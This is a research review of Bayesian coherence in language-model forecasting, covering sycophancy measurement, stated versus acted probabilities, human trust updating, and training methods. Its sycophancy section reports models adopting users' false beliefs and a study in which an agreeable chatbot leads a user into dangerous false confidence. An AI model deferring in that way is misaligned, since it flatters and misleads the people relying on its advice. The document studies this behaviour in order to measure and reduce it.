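Coherent updating protects people less well against a sender who chooses which true findings to pass on. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated scientists comparing an established treatment with a slightly better new one. Policy makers started out sceptical of the new treatment and updated by Bayes' rule on results from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sent them every genuine result that by chance favoured the established treatment. In many simulations, the policy makers became nearly certain that the established treatment was better, while the scientists became nearly certain that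 the new one was. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

However, these policy makers were not fully coherent. They sometimes received the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist and counted it twice, as Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge. They also ignored how the propagandist chose what to send. An adviser can avoid double counting by recognising copies, but it can account for selection only if it knows or suspects that someone has selected the evidence.

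### The user's opinion as evidence

Users also influence the advice they get by stating their opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with false beliefs 64% of the time on average. A model that shifts towards a user's opinion may be flattering the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. But the opinion can also be evidence, which a coherent forecaster should give some weight.

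Atwell and colleagues designed *BASIL* to separate sycophancy from the ordinary effect of hearing an opinion. They ask a model for a probability in three versions of the same prompt: one with no opinion, one in which a named stranger believes the outcome will happen, and one in which the user believes it will. Suppose the model answers 60%, 65% and 75%. An ordinary test would count the full 15-point rise as sycophancy. *BASIL* counts only the 10 points between 65% and 75%, because the same opinion from a stranger also raised the answer by 5 points.

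The models judged how conversations such as negotiations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. They stated a percentage directly. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds for models from 2023 to 2025, and how the extra shift for a user would change a 50% forecast.

| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user's | 50% becomes |
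|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

GPT-4o mini shifted its probabilities mainly because someone held the opinion, while the two Llama models shifted theirs almost entirely because the user held it. The size of the effect depends on how the probabilities are elicited. When the researchers asked for each probability five times with some randomness, the extra shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell to 0.35.

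The stranger is an imperfect control. A user who describes a negotiation may know more about it than a stranger, which would justify giving the user's opinion some extra weight. But mentioning only the stranger's opinion may suggest that the user shares it, in which case the comparison understates the model's deference to the user.

*BASIL* also checks each answer against the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. That calculation covers the evidence in the case but leaves out the opinion, so it does not show how far the opinion should move the model. To work that out, the researchers would need to know how often people hold the opinion when it is true and when it is false. If those rates were 60% and 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and a model at 60% should move to 69%. Kumaran and colleagues could calculate the proper weight in their experiment because they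 stated how accurate the adviser was.

By this measure, deference can make an answer look better. In the factory example, the model put the chance of closure at 35%, when its own numbers implied 50%. If the user says the factory will close and the model moves to 45%, its error falls from 15 points to 5. A model that had started at 60% and moved to 70% would have doubled its error. Atwell and colleagues found both effects, but the increase in error was bound to appear because they looked at cases where a model was already above its target and then moved further up.

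The typical error (root mean square) averaged about 30 percentage points across the six models when the prompt contained no opinion, and 31 when it included the user's. The models were therefore very incoherent even with no opinion to defer to, and removing the deference would have left most of the problem.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers. The extra shift for a user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had mostly learned to treat the two alike, and the total shift for a user fell by only a third.

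Newer models also defer to sources other than the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) by adding a wrong answer to factual questions they had answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as *BASIL* would predict. But they adopted it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, and the rate increased with the source's stated accuracy. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that they were seeking approval.

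Deference is hard to remove safely because a model that resists bad suggestions may also resist good ones. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good corrections. Similarly, prompts against sycophancy reduced the influence of reliable sources as well as users. A test that measures only how rarely a model gives in to users will therefore give high scores to models that also reject correct suggestions.

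A chatbot's deference can harm even a user who updates perfectly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a Bayesian user and a chatbot inclined to agree. The user could become dangerously confident in a false belief, even when the chatbot could not make false claims or when the user knew it might be sycophantic.

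### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

The investor's rule assumes that the adviser's number reflects what the adviser knows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests this with four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. It used three models from 2025: GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 (which reasons before answering) and Llama 4 Scout (which has no reasoning mode). Each model gave a probability in one chat and, in another, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

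In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice contained some information about the patient that its stated probability left out, though usually not much. Using the choice as well as the probability to predict the patient's true condition reduced the error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the others. GPT-5's gap was nearly as large with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning.

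The models' choices mostly followed their stated probabilities. As a model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should shift towards those that suit a sick patient. This shift was clear in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and the results were compatible with it in six more. Only Llama 4 Scout, on the fever task, clearly broke the pattern.

The researchers also checked whether a model's probability of illness matched the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning one more fact about the patient, which is a form of the martingale property. The models were typically much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and those whose choices best matched their probabilities were not reliably more coherent. So a model can act sensibly on incoherent probabilities, and making them coherent would not guarantee that it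 acts on them. Someone who relies on such a model could ask for a probability and a recommendation in separate chats, and look more closely when they disagree.

### How slowly people revise their trust

People might protect themselves from an erratic adviser by trusting it less. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how quickly people do this. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

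How far someone should revise an estimate depends on how firmly they held it. The researchers inferred that firmness by asking participants, before each task, what their estimate would be after one right or one wrong answer. Suppose someone starts at 70%, held as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. If only three of the next ten are right, their estimate should fall to 10 out of 20, or 50%. Participants moved about 52% as far as Bayes' rule required, which would leave this person at about 60%.

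Trust also carried over between tasks. Participants whose final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher began the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same system performed all three tasks, and success at one is some evidence of general ability. The slow updating is the clearer failure, and it matters because participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often.

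The experiment gave people unusually good feedback, whereas a forecast about a factory may take a year to resolve. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how people adjust their trust over repeated natural conversations. Even good feedback on accuracy would not reveal an order effect, because the investor sees the predictions in only one order and never learns what the adviser would have said in the other. Noticing an inconsistency may not protect people either. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which inconsistent AI advice still influenced people's moral judgments.

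### Consistent and wrong

A coherent adviser can still give bad advice. Suppose it updates perfectly but believes that 60% of comparable factories close, when the true figure is 20%. It reaches 87% after the three predictions, whatever their order, so the investor always sells and loses $17,000 on average. The adviser that halves the prior's weight causes that loss in only one of the two orders in the table. Coherence can even make a forecast worse when the inputs are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that models' heuristics beat exact Bayesian calculations from the models' own likelihoods.

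This is a good reason not to judge an adviser by coherence alone, but the coherent adviser's mistake is easier to find and correct. Its final odds of 6.75 are the prior odds of 1.5 multiplied by 3, 3 and 1/2. An expert can check each number separately and see that the prior is wrong. Replacing 1.5 with 0.25 gives odds of 1.125, or 53%, and the same correction works for every similar factory, whatever the evidence and its order. No single correction could fix the other adviser's final answer, because the same three predictions lead it to both 49% and 79%.

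An expert can do this only if the adviser reveals its prior and likelihoods and actually uses them. Language models often do not meet this condition, since their stated likelihoods may have little to do with how they judge the evidence. When the prior and likelihoods are correct, coherent updating directly improves accuracy. In ProteinWorld, the models that updated incoherently ended up assigning the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent did.

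Coherence also matters more when someone with an interest in the decision supplies the evidence. A coherent adviser with the right prior would give 53% to both the factory's owner and the trader betting against the factory, however they arranged the three predictions and no matter how many copies they sent. The owner could still lower the estimate to 27% by withholding one of the predictions of closure, unless the adviser knew that a prediction was missing.

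## Training models to update coherently, or doing the calculation outside them

A developer who wants forecasts that don't depend on how the evidence is arranged can train a language model to update coherently, or have the model judge each piece of evidence and use ordinary software to combine the judgments. Training improves whatever the developer scores, which may be a recommendation, a probability or the agreement between several probabilities, but a model can often raise any of these scores without learning to update.

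### Imitating a program that follows Bayes' rule

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to simulated customers. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the customer chose. A customer who takes a short direct flight for $750 over a long flight for $100 probably cares about duration, stops or both, and later choices help show which.

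A Bayesian program starts with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and rules out those that a customer's choice contradicts. After five rounds, its recommendation matches the customer's choice 81% of the time. None of the eight language models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, got above 58%. Most hardly improved after the first round, and prompting them to reason step by step made little difference. People who did the task for some of the customers reached 47%.

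Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models from 2024 on recorded conversations. The recommendations in these conversations came either from an "oracle" that always knew the customer's choice or from the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds, without written reasoning. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

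| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The model probably learns less from correct answers here because they depend on information it doesn't have. After one round, even the Bayesian program's best guess is right only 58% of the time. A model trained on correct answers has to average out the cases where that guess is wrong, whereas the program's guesses depend only on what the model has seen. With unlimited examples, the two methods should lead to similar recommendations, because training on correct answers also rewards the right conditional probabilities. The group used ten conversations per customer, 6,240 in all, which apparently wasn't enough.

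Models that imitate the program also learn its assumptions. The program treats all preferences as equally likely, but most people like cheap flights. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, say that untrained models often fall back on assumptions such as everyone wanting the cheapest option. When 500 people replaced the simulated customers, the untrained models did well from the first round but never improved. The models that had imitated the program did improve, but they beat the untrained ones only in some model families, perhaps because training had removed a useful prior toward cheap flights.

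With these human customers, the trained models also did better than the program they had imitated. People didn't always choose in line with their stated preferences. A program that rules out every set of preferences a choice contradicts can discard the true set after one careless choice, but the language models were less strict.

### What imitation changes inside the model

A model could recommend the right flights without tracking the customer's preferences in a Bayesian way. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program in 84% of cases, and the version trained on correct answers did so in 69%.

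Linear probes could read beliefs about the customer from the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately in the version trained on Bayesian guesses. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over conversations in which the program gave the highest probability to a certain customer taste, such as a liking for low prices. They then mixed this average into the model's state during other conversations. If a model uses these beliefs, its recommendation should change when the inserted belief favours a different flight and otherwise stay the same. This happened 77% of the time in the version trained on Bayesian guesses, with both kinds of case weighted equally, and 52% of the time, close to chance, in the version trained on correct answers.

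The researchers also exchanged beliefs between the two versions. Giving the other version the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs raised its score from 52% to 61%, while the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-trained version's score from 77% to 61%. So the Bayesian-trained version seems to have better beliefs and to use them better. Some of the remaining gap may come from the exchange itself, since the two versions may not encode a belief in exactly the same way.

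In another experiment, which avoids that problem, the researchers used the program's own formula to calculate the best flight from each version's decoded beliefs. This raised agreement with the program from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained version and from 69% to 78% for the other version. The other version therefore had information about the customer that it wasn't using. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on correct answers cannot give a model usable Bayesian beliefs, but "cannot" is too strong because they tested only one amount of training data.

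Shuffling the first four rounds didn't significantly change either version's average agreement with the program. This is weaker than order invariance, since individual recommendations can flip in both directions and leave the average unchanged. When the researchers restricted the network so that it could only revise a running belief from round to round, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it gather all the rounds only at the end, agreement fell only to 68%. The model seems to rely more on combining the rounds at the end than on updating step by step, which may explain why order matters little. Neither restricted version worked as well as the original, though.

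### Imitating written beliefs as well as actions

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses its own questions. The program is variational, meaning it replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. In one task, it asks a simulated user to compare pairs of films ten times, then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen. In another, it looks for a secret word among 40, with feedback on each letter. In the third, it tries to work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 of their 24 outputs.

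One version of the model learned only the program's questions and decisions. Another also learned to write down the program's current beliefs, such as how much the user seems to value each attribute of a film, before each action.

| Result | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and beliefs | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits correct | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| User's favourite film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
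| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Written beliefs made little difference for the circuits, where most of the answer consists of outputs the model has already seen, but they made a large difference for films. The version that learned only actions asked informative questions but couldn't turn the answers into a recommendation. When the researchers applied an exact calculation to its transcripts, they recovered much of the program's success, so imitating actions had taught the model to collect evidence but not to combine it.

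The written beliefs also introduced an error that coherent forecasters avoid. In about 2% of the word games, the model mistakenly crossed the secret word off its list of candidates, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The program's examples never showed how to recover, so the model repeated one guess until its 40 attempts ran out. These games account for roughly 0.7 of the 1.1 extra attempts the model needed on average.

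A more exact teacher did not always produce a better student. For circuits, the student trained on a program with exact posteriors decoded 84% of the cases, compared with 93% for the student trained on the approximate program. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of this difference.

### Rewarding forecasts by what happens

Imitation requires a program that can calculate the posterior, and nobody has one for news about a factory. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded answers more likely, and it needs only the eventual outcome. The usual reward for a probability *p* is

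reward = 1 − (*p* − outcome)²

Because the Brier score is proper, the correct conditional probability gets the highest reward on average. A bad update can still score well on a single outcome, so training needs many questions.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 report written with the forecasting company Mantic, applies this reward to gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 open model that reasons before it answers. Mantic's software researched about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?" and gave the model a summary of the research on each. On separate questions from a Metaculus tournament, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster who always answers 50% would score 0, and one with perfect foresight would score 100. That means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the true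 outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Without the research summaries and Mantic's tools, training added only 3 points.

The training questions ran to December 2025, but the tournament took place in the second quarter of that year, so some training questions may have contained information about how the test questions turned out. The model also forecast each question only once, so the result measures accuracy and doesn't show how the model revises its forecasts.

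Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule. A likely reason is that log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate a training step. If a model gives 1% to something that happens, its log loss is 6.6 bits, whereas its Brier score cannot exceed 1.

A reward based only on the final number doesn't directly encourage sensible reasoning. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, which allowed stable training on 110,000 questions. Combining seven predictions from its 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a later public recipe, also gives malformed answers a reward of zero, so a model can't avoid a hard question by failing to answer it.

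Open-ended questions create another problem, because the model has to name an outcome as well as give its probability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model with its reasoning mode on, on about 50,000 questions that they generated from news stories. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, their version of the Brier reward averages

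2*pq* − *q*²

The expected reward is highest, at *p*², when *q* equals *p*. On a hard question, where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, even a perfect forecaster gets an expected reward of only 0.0025. A model that answers "unknown" with a probability of zero loses almost nothing, so the reward gives it little incentive to look for a better guess. Chandak and colleagues found that using this reward alone hurt exploration on hard questions. Rewarding only correct answers hurt calibration, because the stated probability then had no effect on the reward. They added the two rewards together, which encourages the model to find better answers while still giving it the highest expected reward for stating its honest probability.

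### Training on decisions

An investor with a 70% threshold and three analysts can make every decision correctly without calculating a probability, by selling only if all three predict closure. Rewarding a model for good decisions may teach it a rule like this instead of how to update its probabilities.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by splitting the cost of a decision:

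total loss = loss from acting on the stated probability + difference made by the actual choice

Suppose the correct probability of closure is 53%, and a model states 79% but advises the investor to keep the shares. Acting on 79% would lose the investor $17,000 on average, but the model's advice avoids that loss. The two parts of the loss are therefore $17,000 and −$17,000, which sum to zero even though the stated probability is 26 points too high.

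Sun and colleagues used problems with a known posterior and rewarded models for stating probabilities close to it, so the reward didn't depend on chance outcomes. Training on probabilities made them more accurate but didn't necessarily improve decisions. Training on decisions improved decisions without a matching improvement in probabilities, which suggests the models learned a shortcut. Training on both improved both, but only reliably when the test questions had the same format as the training questions. These findings held across model families. A developer who wants to show users a probability therefore has to reward the probability itself.

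The same kind of reward could teach a model to discount reports from a shared source. Shao and colleagues built problems that would suit this training because they have an exact posterior at every level of correlation.

### Whether rewarding forecasts corrects the updates

If a model gives the correct probability both before and after a piece of evidence, the update between them is correct too. Igoe and colleagues tested how well this works in practice by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32,000 hypotheses from each of three fields of biology, with up to 16 experimental results per hypothesis. They trained two of their Ibis0 models with the Brier reward and the classifier with log loss. Both methods scored individual forecasts, never the change from one forecast to the next.

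The group checked the size of the updates by comparing them with how often the hypotheses proved true. Suppose a model raises its odds on some hypotheses tenfold after a new result. If those updates are the right size, the odds that these hypotheses are true should be ten times the odds for hypotheses that started at the same probability and hardly changed. The table gives the slope of this relation on the log-odds scale, where 1 is correct and a lower value means over-reaction. None of these models wrote out reasoning.

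| Model | Slope | Real change when stated odds rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.13 | × 1.3 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.41 | × 2.6 |
| Ibis0 | 0.89 | × 7.8 |

The Brier reward nearly removed the over-reaction. This is the strongest evidence here that rewarding forecasts can improve updates that the reward never scores directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both with reasoning on, fell between the untrained Qwen3 and Ibis0.

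A proper reward alone doesn't guarantee updates of the right size. The classifier was trained with log loss, which is also a proper score, and its forecasts were the most accurate of all, with a Brier score of 0.177. Its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been. However, the classifier also produces its number in a different way from Ibis0, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the output method.

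Simple corrections could achieve part of what training does. When the group adjusted the original models' probabilities with a formula fitted to known outcomes, the models' calibration came close to that of Ibis0. But such a formula can't improve how well a model separates true hypotheses from false ones, because it doesn't change how the hypotheses are ranked.

### Penalising inconsistency directly

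A developer could also penalise a model whenever its probabilities contradict each other. For the martingale property, the penalty might be the squared difference between the prior and the average of the possible posteriors. The table shows this penalty for four forecasters who start at 20% and are waiting for the first analyst's prediction about the factory, along with the Brier score each can expect afterwards.

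| Forecaster | Penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0 | 0.140 |
| Never moves from 20% | 0 | 0.160 |
| Gives the evidence half its weight | 0.00005 | 0.145 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.06 | 0.204 |

The penalty detects a forecaster who ignores the prior, but it can't distinguish coherent updating from never updating. For a model that over-reacts, the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to stop responding to evidence. A Brier reward would favour the coherent forecaster, but only by 0.02 on average, so a large enough weight on the penalty could mask this difference in noisy training.

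Penalties for breaking other rules of probability can be harder to avoid this way. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything fails the multiplication check that Paleka and colleagues used. But a model could still pass by giving consistent probabilities that are unrelated to the world.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model to keep its repeated answers stable, and its confidence became less accurate on school science questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues rewarded accuracy and consistency together and improved both. Self-training can also increase coherence without an explicit penalty for incoherence. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, small models based on the T5 architecture became more coherent after training on texts they had generated themselves. That result is from 2023 and concerns an artificial language, so it is weak evidence about forecasts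 from news.

### Leaving the arithmetic to software

Software that applies Bayes' rule cannot neglect the prior or add up the evidence incorrectly, but the language model or someone else still has to supply the hypotheses and likelihoods. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) described an early example in *BIRD*. A model listed the factors that bear on a question, and a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, calculated the answer. They reported estimates 30% better than the ones models gave directly, but those models are now far out of date.

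BED-LLM, the framework that Filbry and colleagues compared with unaided models in Twenty Questions, has the language model judge one animal at a time. The software keeps the probabilities and works out how much each question should reveal:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the animal is known

Suppose four animals are equally likely. A question whose answer is certainly "yes" for two of them and "no" for the other two gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information. A question whose answer is a toss-up whichever animal is correct gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the answer is just as hard to predict but doesn't narrow the list.

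Much of the probability model therefore sits outside the language model. The main drawbacks are the extra model calls at every turn, which Li and colleagues note about such methods, and the dependence on the list of candidates. If the correct animal isn't on the list, the framework can't find it, even with perfect arithmetic. The framework also helps less now, since recent models with reasoning turned on found the animal about as often without it.

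Software can help choose evidence even when a model's probabilities are already good. Igoe and colleagues asked models to pick the most informative of 16 experiments. Trained Ibis0 did no better than other models when it picked directly. When software used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate the expected information from each experiment, the first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with 0.062 for the best model that chose directly. This comparison somewhat favors the software because the researchers measured the reduction with Ibis0's own probabilities. Belief in the true answer rose only slightly faster with this method than with Claude Opus 5.

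Software can also track how reliable each source is. In *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a program uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of each adviser's reliability whenever someone verifies an answer. It then reduces the influence of weak advisers or tells the main model to ignore them all. On a set of harder questions, Qwen3-14B (2025) got 66.5% right without advice. When the researchers made nearly all the advice misleading, accuracy fell to 50.6% with the advice in the prompt, but was 68.6% with the program. However, the formula has no term for advisers who share a source, so the program wouldn't detect when two of them repeated the same mistake.

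### A written belief or an explicit calculation

Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, stores a belief outside the model but relies on the model to update it. The agent researches a question in up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes a record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The next prompt includes this record. Murphy calls the process Bayesian in form only, since the model writes each new probability without applying a formula.

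Murphy tested the stored belief on 400 ForecastBench questions, averaging five runs per question. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, released in late 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both from 2026. The results are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), where higher is better.

| Model | Without stored belief | Change with stored belief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
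| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 to +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +1.1 to +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

Nearly all the gain came from questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the prompt included the current market or crowd forecast. On these questions, the stored belief improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. Copying the market or crowd forecast would have scored about 0.034, so without the stored belief, the model's research made its forecasts worse than the number it had been given. The stored belief may have helped by reminding the model of that number. It also came with much closer agreement between repeated runs with Gemini, but not with GPT-5.4, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

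A coherent forecaster needs only its current posterior and the new evidence, provided that the posterior covers everything relevant. Murphy tested something similar by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro only its latest record and latest search result instead of the full history. On the 92 questions with complete results, the Brier Index was 75.1 with the shorter input and 72.7 with the full history. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +4.4, so the shorter input was probably no worse, but the test doesn't establish that it was better.

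The individual updates could still be incoherent. In one run, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The agent's probability went from 50% to 5% after one search, then to 65% when it found the executive order that changed the name. It stayed at 65% through several more searches, then fell to 28% when the agent submitted its forecast, only because the agent had reconsidered facts it already had, including that the site used fixed map images. The revision was sensible, since the site did not change the name in time, but a coherent forecaster would have made it when those facts first appeared.

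Murphy also tried the explicit calculation. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. Software added 0.5 to each score, divided one by the other and used the ratio as a likelihood ratio:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + *α* × sum of the log ratios

The weight *α* reduces the effect of the evidence. With scores of 8 and 2, the ratio is 8.5/2.5, or 3.4. An *α* of 0.35, the best value for the most successful version, reduces this to about 1.5, so a forecast of 20% rises to 28% instead of the 46% it would reach without the weight.

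On 80 questions with the same search results, the initial probabilities had a Brier Index of 63.1. The best explicit calculation raised this to 65.7, and the model's own written updates raised it to 70.4. In Brier scores, the calculation achieved about two-fifths of the improvement that the written updates did. The calculation did clearly worse even though Murphy chose *α* on the same questions, which should have helped it.

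The likelihoods were the weak point. A typical search result had more than 7,500 characters, and judging how probable such a text is given a future event is much harder than judging whether a zebra has stripes. A typicality score is also only a rough substitute for a probability. In the simplest versions, which rated each search result without considering what the agent already knew, the best *α* was 0.05, which gives the ratings almost no weight. Asking for the likelihood ratio directly worked even worse, and the ratio was often in the wrong direction.

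Overlap between search results is another reason for a low *α*. If three results repeat one story, an *α* of 1/3 correctly counts the story once, but the same *α* discards two-thirds of the evidence when the results are independent. No single value suits both cases, so the calculation requires information about which results share a source.

Chen and colleagues also found that models' direct judgments often beat exact updating from the models' own likelihoods. External calculation has worked best where the prompt or the task's rules determine the likelihoods, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro ran code in ProteinWorld. For ordinary news, Murphy's results favour letting the model revise its probability in a written record.

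### How far each method carries over

Qiu and colleagues tested their flight-trained models on hotels and on a simulated online shop with real product descriptions. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round.

| Model | Hotels: untrained | Hotels: correct answers | Hotels: Bayesian guesses | Shop: untrained | Shop: correct answers | Shop: Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
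| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 | 43 | 66 | 69 |

van Steenkiste and Linzen describe these as entirely different domains. That is generous for hotels, which also have four features and a customer with fixed preferences. The shop is a harder test, because its products have long descriptions and nobody could easily write a Bayesian program for it. But it still involves learning one person's tastes from a series of choices.

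When Li and colleagues trained a model on two of their three tasks, it did no better on the third than the untrained model, within the margin of error. Their tasks had less in common than Qiu and colleagues' tasks, since learning how a person weighs the qualities of a film involves different steps from eliminating words, and their model also had to choose its own questions. Qiu and colleagues may therefore have taught their models a general way of learning preferences rather than Bayesian updating itself.

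The benefits of training on outcomes have carried over to more varied subjects, mainly as better calibration. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also made their model's confidence more accurate on tests of science and general knowledge. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, reports mixed results for consistency on questions about 2025 to 2028. Violations of the check that compares a prior with the average of its possible posteriors fell by 18%, measured by the profit a trader could guarantee. But violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% rose by 46%. The training questions asked for one answer and its probability, so nothing in the reward connected an event with its opposite.

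Igoe and colleagues trained their classifier on two fields of biology and tested it on the third. The classifier stayed calibrated in the new field but lost its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The group had made exactly half the hypotheses true in every field, so the classifier may simply have learned that base rate. If so, it would be miscalibrated in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true.

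Training a model to imitate a Bayesian program has the best evidence of transferring to new tasks that require revision over several rounds, but only within tasks about preferences. Training with outcome rewards has the best evidence of transfer across subjects, though that evidence concerns the accuracy of single probabilities more than the changes between them. The transfer tests for both methods leave out copied reports and sources of known reliability, so they don't show whether either method would keep a model from counting the same evidence twice.

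Software that applies Bayes' rule works the same way for every subject and needs no retraining. Each new problem still needs a list of hypotheses, a prior, likelihoods, and a judgment about which reports overlap.
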